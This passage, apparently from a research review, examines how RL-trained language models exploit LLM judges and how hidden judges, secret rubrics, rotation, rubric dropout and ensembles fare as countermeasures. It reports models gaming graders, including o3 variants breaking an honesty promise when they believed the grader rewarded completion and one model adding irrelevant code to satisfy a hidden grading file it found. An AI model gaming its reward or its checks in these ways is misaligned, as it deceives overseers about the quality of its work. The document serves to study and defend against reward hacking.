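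Those runs may also understate what retraining can do. Their rule rejected one exact pattern and left the judge otherwise unchanged, whereas the sentences Zhao and colleagues added also taught their judge to reject blank spaces and colons. A repair that covers a whole family of exploits removes many of the exploits that would have come next. But retraining can also make a judge more lenient towards some answers, so it will probably reduce exposure to the next exploit but may not.

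The best evidence that later exploits do less harm comes from Wolf and colleagues. The gold score collapsed in the first round but improved in later ones, as long as the policy restarted each time. If each repair had replaced one exploit with an equally bad one, the score would have collapsed in every round. Beigi and colleagues' retrained reward model also led to less sycophancy and test gaming than the original. The results of *HPSv3++* are less clear, because the new judge protected one measure of quality but another fell further.

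Lower harm on a gold check can also mean that the remaining exploits are harder to detect. Repeated retraining removes the exploits that the labeller can detect and leaves the rest. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, an answer that fooled the 7-billion-parameter model would have received a good label in every round and a good gold score at the end. The invented usage policies fooled gpt-oss-120b in the same way. If developers had used gpt-oss-120b to label new outputs from the model being trained, each round of retraining would have taught the judge to reward the exploit more.

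## Whether a hidden judge is safer

Keeping a judge's prompt or rubric secret offers little protection if developers still train on its scores. If they keep its scores out of training, the judge can expose exploits unless they fool it too.

### Secret prompts and rubrics

A policy can exploit a judge without access to its workings. GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average, whatever the reason for the score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the scores were the policies' only source of information about the planted preferences, yet the policies exploited six of the eight.

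Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rubric a policy picks up from scores alone. At regular points in training, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each question. They then removed the rubric and calculated how likely the same policy was to write those answers without it. The measure is

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

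The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it could see the rubric. With a strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although the policy never saw a rubric in that time. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through. By then the policy was learning the judge's mistakes more than the content of the rubrics.

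Secrecy can still make an exploit harder to find, because a policy that can read its rubric may write to it straight away instead of finding the exploit by trial and error. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, show how much knowing what the grader rewards can matter. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned copies on invented documents. Some copies were given documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others were given documents implying the reverse.

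The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. Copies of a late version broke it 87 percent of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In another example, picked by the researchers as an illustration, a model found a hidden grading file in its sandbox and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it.

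It therefore makes sense to keep grading files out of an agent's reach, but a capable model can also guess what a grader is likely to check. The same paper cites early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that did this and adjusted their answers to suit.

### What theory says about secret rules

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem with people, called strategic classification. For example, a bank decides who gets a loan, and applicants change whatever they can to qualify, such as by opening more credit cards. The standard theory assumes applicants know the bank's rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens if the bank keeps the rule secret and applicants have to infer it from other people's results.

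Suppose the bank wants to lend to everyone whose score is at least 0, and applicants will raise their scores by up to 2 points to get a loan. If the rule is public, the bank can set the bar at 2. Everyone who starts at 0 or above can reach it, and nobody else will try. Suppose instead that the bank keeps the bar at 2 but hides it, and applicants believe it is at 1.9. Those who start between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores to 1.9, and those who start between 1.9 and 2 stay where they are. The bank rejects both groups, so an error of 0.1 in the applicants' estimate excludes every qualified person who started below 2.

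Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the bank's error rate the price of opacity. They estimated it with 20,222 records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, using the site's own risk scores as the truth. When applicants had seen only a few decisions, secrecy cost the bank about 9 percentage points of accuracy. When they had seen 4,096, it still cost about 4 points. (Secrecy can also help the bank, if the applicants' mistakes happen to cancel out its own.)

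Later work reaches similar conclusions under other assumptions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that revealing part of a rule can make decisions more accurate, because the information may help qualified people pass without helping unqualified people enough to pass. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people respond to an average of past rules, and hiding the current rule leads to more mistakes.

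The comparison with AI training is loose, however. Secrecy hurts the bank because it has set a stricter threshold on the assumption that good applicants will know what they need to do to meet it. A frozen AI judge usually makes no such allowance, so hiding its rubric does no comparable harm. Applicants also see few decisions and give something up with every change they make. The policy in Lyu and colleagues' runs received 76,800 verdicts on its own attempts and had no KL penalty for changing its answers. Finally, the applicants in this model cannot become more creditworthy, whereas training is meant to improve the policy's answers.

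The theory is therefore a poor argument for showing the policy the rubric it is graded on. It does support the weaker claim that people can learn a secret rule from its decisions, and a policy in training gets far more decisions to learn from than any loan applicant.

### What a judge outside training can detect

If a judge's scores never enter training, training doesn't directly push the policy towards that judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues use such a judge as an alarm. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger hidden judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to a separate set of questions, and the researchers check whether the gap between their scores is widening. If one judge always gives 5 points too many, that doesn't affect how the gap changes over training. But a bias can also grow. If both judges overrate long answers and the policy's answers get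 longer, both scores rise together and the alarm may not go off.

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. They measured both misreadings of the rubric and omissions from it with a hidden panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they kept out of training.

To detect misreadings, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. They counted a new mark as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the true error rates may be higher.

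| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | New marks that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Medical policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weak judge. The judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often: it accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer had not said, or accepted a loosely related statement. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in almost the same proportions. This suggests that judges tend to misread rubrics in similar ways, which would make a second judge less useful for catching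 the first one's mistakes.

To detect omissions in the rubric, the researchers asked the same panel to compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. For the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

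The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90 percent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 percent to correctness or things to avoid. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. A hidden judge with the same rubric would have given higher scores too, however strong its model, and the decline was detectable only because the panel used different criteria.

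*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar problem in medical consultations. Training raised the policy's score for covering the required content by 5 points and lowered its score for appropriateness by 28. The decline appeared only on criteria the researchers had kept out of training. A judge from the same family as the training judge also detected the decline but understated it.

The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but the panel may share blind spots with the training judges. The researchers also did only one training run for each set-up, so the exact percentages could change if they repeated the experiment.

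A monitor can look for signs of hacking in the training logs instead of acting as a second judge. The researchers who planted preferences in a judge also built an AI agent that does this, using the logged prompts, answers and scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, reports that the agent flagged all six hacked runs without seeing the judge. Those exploits, such as phrases of blessing and self-praise, were easier to spot than a subtle factual error would be.

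### Whether exploits fool judges outside training

To test whether exploits carry over to other judges, Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts on GSM8K problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

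A hidden check used a simple program to match the final answers against the known solutions, so persuasive reasoning could not influence it. Its results were never used in training. On 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

The model was judging its own work, so it might have become a more lenient judge. To test this, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65 percent of the earlier answers and 89 percent of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap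 between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy hardly changed.

Zhou then gave the answers to four judges that were not used in training. The table shows the run in which the exploits carried over least. The last column is calculated from the other two and the policy's accuracy.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Lead of correct over wrong answers in acceptance rate (points) | All answers accepted (%) |
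|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1 → 90.6 | 31.3 → 5.9 | 72 → 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 56.8 | 27.0 → 8.2 | 54 → 58 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 → 91.8 | 20.7 → 5.1 | 81 → 93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 → 83.3 | 36.0 → 10.2 | 66 → 85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 → 76.6 | 37.7 → 16.5 | 65 → 80 |

A developer using any of these four as a hidden judge would have seen progress where there was none. With Qwen3-8B, the measured gain would have been about 19 points, almost as large as the training judge's 20, so Yang and colleagues' alarm would have detected almost nothing. Llama would have been the most useful, because its acceptance rate rose by only about 5 points and the growing gap between it and the training judge might have prompted someone to investigate.

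Llama judges also held up fairly well in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. On Haosen Wang's measure of depth, the share of the possible rise in the false-positive rate, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.05 and −0.18 on answers learned against the smallest Qwen judge. (A negative value means that it accepted them less often than ordinary wrong answers.) On those learned against the two larger judges, it scored between 0.07 and 0.36. The Llama judge in Zhou's table works out at 0.17 on this scale, and Gemma at 0.65. (The comparison is rough, because Wang tested only answers that had already fooled a Qwen judge, while Zhou tested all wrong answers.)

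One possible explanation is that a weak judge has flaws that other judges do not share, whereas only a generally convincing answer will fool a strong one. If so, a hidden judge would become less useful as the training judge improved. Wang's evidence for this is thin. It comes from one Llama judge, and some of the answers learned against the largest Qwen judge were correct ones that the software had misread.

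A judge from a different family is therefore a better choice than a larger one from the same family, but it is no guarantee. Gemma also came from a different family, and Liu and colleagues found invented usage policies that fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in training. In Zhou's experiments, requiring judges from three families to agree did not solve the problem, though a judge that committed to its own answer first rejected almost all wrong answers.

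### How large the gap can get

The gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy has a ceiling. If a is the policy's accuracy, then

gap = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × share of correct answers rejected ≤ 1 − a

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. It then overstates accuracy by exactly the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou compared this ceiling with the gap after self-play in several settings:

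| Setting | Accuracy before training (%) | Ceiling on the gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 |

(TruthfulQA tests factual questions that people often get wrong. The third row uses a harder variant of GSM8K.)

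To keep accuracy low in the first two settings, Zhou turned off the model's reasoning and asked for only a final answer and a brief trace of the working. The headline result therefore comes from a model that was much worse at these problems than it needed to be. With reasoning turned on, the gap was small.

A judge can be easy to fool even when the gap is small. In the third setting, the judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because few wrong answers were left. The risk is larger on tasks that a policy usually fails, and developers often want to train on such tasks.

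The result was less consistent when Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The gap widened from 41 points to between 56 and 63 in three of five runs, but did not widen in the other two. When a Qwen judge not used in training re-examined two of the three hacked runs, its false-positive rate rose from 35 percent to 62 percent in one and 64 percent in the other, so the exploits carried over from Gemma to Qwen as well.

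### Leakage through selection

Even if a hidden judge's scores never enter training, they can influence which model the developers keep. Suppose a run produces 30 equally good checkpoints and the hidden judge scores each with independent, normally distributed noise. The highest of 30 such scores is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the true value. If each checkpoint's true pass rate is 50 percent and the judge tests each one on its own 200 prompts, the standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points. The top-scoring checkpoint would then appear to pass about 57 percent of the time, although it is no better than the rest.

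This inflation grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 standard deviations for the best of four and 1.77 for the best of sixteen. The inflation is smaller when all checkpoints face the same prompts, because their errors are then partly correlated. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 2.04 to 1.44 standard deviations for the best of 30. If the checkpoints differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real.

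Random noise in the hidden judge's scores makes the winning checkpoint look better than it is but does not favour exploits, whereas a consistent bias does. If the judge overrates long answers, choosing its favourite checkpoint will tend to select the most long-winded one. But a single choice among 30 checkpoints reveals far less about the judge than training on its scores would. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes this kind of argument precise. A choice among 30 options can increase the probability of being misled by chance at most thirtyfold. If each checkpoint's score had a 0.1 percent chance of being badly wrong, the chance that the winner's score was badly wrong would be at most 3 percent.

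The danger grows when developers reuse a hidden test and let each result guide the next experiment. Hu and Tang studied this with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. Each model proposed four versions at a time and kept the best if it scored higher than the current one on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on items not used for selection, and with 256 items, they were 1 to 5 points higher. The tests had known answers, so the inflation came from selection, not from a judge's mistakes.

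Reuse can also make developers too cautious. Suppose the current model has a true score of 70 but got 75 through luck. A new version with a true score of 72 will look worse unless it is lucky on the same items. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use this effect as a safeguard, since it makes developers less likely to adopt an update that does not help. But developers may also reject real improvements.

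The simplest precaution is to test the chosen model on fresh items. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

When fresh items are scarce, developers can limit what each test reveals. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method compares a result on the training data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it only confirms this; otherwise, it returns the hidden-data result with added noise. Developers can then run a very large number of checks, as long as only a limited number reveal overfitting.

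*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar method for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method releases a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. With a best score of 80 and a margin of 1, a submission that scores 80.5 gets back 80, while one that scores 81.7 gets back 82 after rounding. Contestants cannot build on small lucky gains because they never see them. With n test items and k submissions, the error grows no faster than about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so even many submissions add little error. Overfitting may also be milder in practice than in theory, as Blum and Hardt found little of it in the real competition they examined.

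Both methods protect against luck in the choice of test items, but neither corrects a judge that consistently prefers the wrong answers. Testing on more items would only measure that preference more precisely.

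## Whether rotating or combining judges helps

A hidden judge is useful only if it doesn't share the training judge's flaws. Training on several judges has the same limitation. Switching between them or combining their scores at every step should work against an exploit that fools one judge, but not against one that fools them all.

### What rotation rewards

If developers pick one of three judges at random at each training step, an answer's expected reward is the average of the three judges' scores. An ensemble that averages the scores would give the same reward. Rotation differs only in adding noise, because the reward at each step depends on which judge is picked.

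The following example is invented. It gives the share of attempts that each judge accepts for two exploits.

| Exploit | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A policy trained on the first judge alone would favour A. With rotation it would favour B, which earns 0.50 on average against A's 0.37. Rotation removes most of the reward for an exploit specific to one judge, but B earns as much as before. If honest attempts earned only 0.2, both exploits would still earn more, so the policy would learn B instead of A.

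With GRPO, rotating judges only approximately matches averaging them. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so a judge whose scores range over ten points has no more influence on its own steps than one whose scores range over one point. In a plain average, the judge with the wider range would dominate. Rotation therefore behaves more like an average of standardised scores.

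### One judge per group, and frequent changes

GRPO compares the answers in a group with one another, so they all need the same judge. Suppose a group contains eight equally good answers, and a lenient judge would give each 0.8 while a strict judge would give each 0.2. If one judge marks all eight, the scores are equal and every advantage is zero. If each judge marks four, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The lenient judge's four answers then get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so the update reinforces four answers only because the lenient judge marked them.

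*AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use tools, draws a judge prompt at random for every call so that a policy cannot adapt to one fixed prompt. When a single call ranks all the attempts at a task, they share a prompt. When the judge scores each attempt separately, they may not. (The toolkit's judge is mainly for evaluation reports, where this matters less.)

How long the policy stays with one judge also matters. Suppose that each step with Judge 1 multiplies the odds of exploit A over an honest answer by 1.1, and each step with either of the other two judges multiplies them by 0.95. One step with each judge multiplies the odds by 1.1 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.993, so A slowly disappears if the judges rotate at every step. But 100 consecutive steps with Judge 1 multiply the odds by almost 14,000. If A started at odds of 1 to 1,000, it would then make up 93 percent of the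 policy's answers.

Training for 200 steps with the other two judges could undo this only by reinforcing better answers, and 57 percent of the time a group would have none, because all eight answers would be exploit A. Wolf and colleagues' hacked policies failed to recover in much the same way when training continued against a retrained judge. If each judge is used for a long stretch, the final policy may also carry exploits that work on the last judge. Drawing a judge at random at every step largely avoids both problems.

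### Rotating whole judges

No published experiment seems to have rotated whole judges during training and tracked the resulting exploits. A direct test would train the same policy separately against each judge, their average score and a rotation of the judges, then compare the outputs with ground truth.

The closest evidence comes from *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), which measured accuracy but not exploits. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of questions with known answers, using four 7-billion-parameter reward models. For each question, Llama wrote 30 answers, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained Llama with DPO on ten pairs of better and worse answers.

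| Source of the rankings | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (trained on human-written answers only) | 71.83 |
| One reward model throughout, averaged over the four | 73.62 |
| Mean of all four scores | 73.65 |
| One reward model at random for each batch | 74.74 |
| The leaderboard's top reward model throughout | 74.87 |
| The four reward models in a set order | 74.95 |
| Only the pairs on which the four agree most | 75.41 |
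| LASeR | 76.32 |

Both kinds of rotation scored about a point above the mean score and about the same as the reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard. This modestly favours rotation, since developers often don't know in advance which judge will suit their task. However, rotation took 25 rounds of training to converge, while the other methods took 10, so it saves less computing than it appears to. Most of the figures also come from single runs.

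Rotation and averaging can give different results here because DPO uses only the order of the two answers in a pair. When scores are averaged, a reward model with widely spread scores can determine that order, but in a rotation it determines the order only in its own share of the batches. Nguyen and colleagues blame the ensemble's lower accuracy on conflicts between the reward models, some of which often ranked the same answers differently.

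LASeR chooses a reward model for each batch. It favours the models whose preferences the policy has learned most easily, but still tries the others occasionally. This gave the best accuracy, but it could be risky with a flawed judge, because a crude preference, such as one for longer answers, is also easy to learn.

### Rotating the criteria

Rubric Dropout provides better evidence on exploits, although it varies the judge's criteria rather than the judge itself. In their August 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold check.

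The training rubrics had nearly 30 criteria on average. At each step, the software dropped about 30 or 50 percent of them at random, always keeping at least three, and scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the criteria that remained. Both judges used complete rubrics in the regular checks on separate test questions.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. The gold score fell much further on science, from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent at step 600.

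Dropout hardly changed the peak gold scores but made the decline smaller. On science, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score fell by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30 percent dropout and 16.4 points with 50 percent. Even 50 percent dropout prevented only about a quarter of the decline. The table gives the average gold score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
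|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Policies trained with and without dropout scored almost the same on the complete training rubrics, between 92 and 98 percent, so the improvement did not come from slower training. When Yang and colleagues trained the largest policies for two passes through the data, those with dropout stayed ahead. Dropout therefore did more than delay the same decline by a few hundred steps.

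Without dropout, the answers late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Dropout preserved more of the content. On science criteria that required a comparison, the largest policy's gold pass rate at step 600 was 55.9 percent with 50 percent dropout and 41.9 percent without. On criteria that required an example, the rates were 63.4 and 59.5 percent.

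On the medical questions, dropout rates from 20 to 50 percent gave slightly higher late gold scores than no dropout, while 60 percent gave a slightly lower score, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most. This lowered the late gold score from 28.2 to 27.0, possibly because the policy was exploiting those same criteria.

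Dropping half the criteria removes less than half of the reward signal, because many criteria overlap. In a small check on science answers, random 50 percent dropout removed only about 20 percent of the variation in scores. For example, a medical rubric on a common elbow injury in small children had three criteria about the injury becoming rare after the age of five. A second version of the method, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit.

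With half the rubric dropped, Block Dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and policy size. The largest of these gains is doubtful. It comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, the only case in which the researchers ran each method twice:

| Method | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 26.2 | 23.1 |
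| Block Dropout | 25.1 | 25.9 |

The 2.8-point difference is between the second runs; in the first runs, ordinary dropout did better. Two runs of ordinary dropout with the same settings also differed by 3.1 points, and the lower one scored no better than the run without dropout. Any of the medical gains in the larger table could therefore be due to chance. The science results are firmer, since dropout helped at every size and the largest gain was 7 points.

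Dropout also doesn't change how the judge interprets each criterion. An answer that misleads GPT-4o-mini into marking criteria as met can still earn that credit on whichever criteria remain. With dropout, 29.5 percent of all science criteria were marked as met by the training judge but not by the gold judge, compared with 37.3 percent without it. Dropout also can't help with anything the rubric omits, such as correctness, which Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics mostly left out. Rotating whole judges might reduce misreadings further if the judges misread different things.

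### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have been testing ensembles for longer than they have been testing rotation. Coste and colleagues optimised a policy of 1.4 billion parameters against their five reward models, which were much smaller. They combined the models' scores using the mean, the lowest score or the disagreement penalty.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, taking the lowest of the judges' scores or penalising disagreement between judges prevented over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

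Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious methods reduced the fall in quality but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models rose to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy was trained on their mean score, but by only about 20 percent under the disagreement penalty. This suggests that training on the mean moved the policy towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

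Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences from real annotators. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members did not.

Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members had different pretraining than when they shared it. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models picked the best of many summaries, and a separate, larger reward model compared the pick with the starting policy's summary. It preferred the pick 85.3 percent of the time for a single reward model, 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90 percent for an ensemble with different pretraining.

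Yet the policies still learned exploits that every member rewarded:

- A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data had that format, whether annotators had preferred them or not.
- A policy trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. The annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries.
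- A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them.

Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement does not help if all the models give an output similar, overly high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Similarly, Hong and colleagues' image generators still produced oversaturated colours when an object detector was added to the preference model.

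*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of both results. If the reward models' errors cancel out on average, the policy trained on an ensemble approaches the one that the true reward would produce as the ensemble grows. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that best fits the biased average, so adding more models with the same bias only makes it fit that bias more exactly.

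### How many judges a panel is worth

Language models from different companies might seem more varied than five copies of one reward model. Several recent studies measure this by estimating how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent judges when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1.

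*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where language models checked product labels for online shops, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its panel of 21 model-and-prompt combinations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it still did better than any single member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that its ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two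 of those judges, which differed only in training seed, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

These figures measure the judges' errors on ordinary test items. A panel is likely to do worse as a training reward, because training favours answers that its members misjudge in the same way.

### Training against several language models

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether several evaluators could prevent an exploit that one had failed to stop. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics with a method related to GRPO. The evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

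With the policy acting as its own evaluator, accuracy at first rose from about 30 to over 90 percent, nearly matching training on the true answers. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and to state that no other conclusion was logical.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had again learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

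Averaging logarithms penalises a single low score more than an ordinary average does. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of only 0.29. One very low probability would therefore have reduced the policy's reward substantially, and the collapse suggests that such low probabilities were too rare to prevent it.

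Showing the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding three evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1 percent it declined only slightly. So few may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives an answer. An evaluator that can see the correct answer might give a wrong one a probability of 0.0001, for a reward of −9.2, whereas a probability of 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01. The researchers did not divide by the standard deviation, so groups with such widely spread rewards produced much larger updates than other groups.

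Zhou tested a stricter panel on the arithmetic answers from his self-play runs. An answer passed only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted it. When the model had trained against the Qwen judge alone, the panel accepted 65 percent of its wrong answers on average over three runs, and 55 percent in the run where the exploits carried over least.

In the first of these runs, Llama alone accepted 57 percent, so adding the other two judges made almost no difference. The panel also rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

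Zhou then used the verdict of the three-judge panel as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, and accuracy did not improve. The policy had learned to write errors that also passed a judge outside the panel, Qwen3-14B, which went from accepting 56 percent of the wrong answers to 85 percent.

### Zhou's proof and its assumption

Zhou's proof explains why no way of counting the votes solves this problem. It assumes that every wrong answer has some level of plausibility, and that each judge becomes more likely to accept an answer, or at least no less likely, as its plausibility rises. Among equally plausible answers, the judges' errors are unrelated. The argument then has three steps:

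1. For each judge, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and let the judge accept the answer if the number is below its probability of accepting. If the answer becomes more plausible and the numbers stay the same, some rejections may turn into acceptances, but no acceptance turns into a rejection.
2. Take any voting rule in which an extra acceptance can never hurt an answer. Under such a rule, greater plausibility can never turn a pass into a fail, so the panel too becomes more likely to accept wrong answers as they become more plausible.
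3. The panel passes any answer that all its members accept. Its probability of accepting is therefore at least the product of the individual probabilities, which approaches 1 wherever each of them does.

Suppose three judges, each erring independently, accept 90 percent of convincing wrong answers and 10 percent of unconvincing ones. If all three must accept an answer, 73 percent of the convincing wrong answers get through. If a majority is enough, 97 percent get through, which is worse than with a single judge. Both rules reject nearly all the unconvincing wrong answers, so they seem to work well until training makes the wrong answers convincing.

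The third step doesn't need the restriction on voting rules. It applies to any method that passes an answer when all the judges accept it. That includes penalising disagreement, since there is no penalty when the judges agree, and rotation, since whichever judge is in use will accept the answer.

However, the proof doesn't show that there are answers every judge would accept. If one judge on a panel that requires unanimity never accepts more than 5 percent of wrong answers at any level of plausibility, the panel won't either.

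Zhou's figures allow a rough test of the assumption that judges share one sense of plausibility. If they do, most wrong answers that fool the strictest judge should also fool the others, so the panel should accept almost as many wrong answers as the strictest judge does alone. The last column below multiplies the three judges' separate rates to give the panel's expected rate if their errors were unrelated.

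| Wrong answers | Accepted by the strictest judge (%) | Accepted by all three (%) | Expected if errors were unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, before training | 48.0 | 43.8 | 23.9 |
| Arithmetic, after training | 56.8 | 55.2 | 47.2 |
| Code, no training | 25.7 | 16.4 | 6.9 |

(The code panel had Qwen3-8B in place of Llama and a smaller Qwen model in place of Qwen3-4B.)

The arithmetic results fit the assumption well, even before training. The code results fit it only partly. The panel accepted about a third fewer wrong programs than its strictest member, so the judges can't have shared all their flaws.

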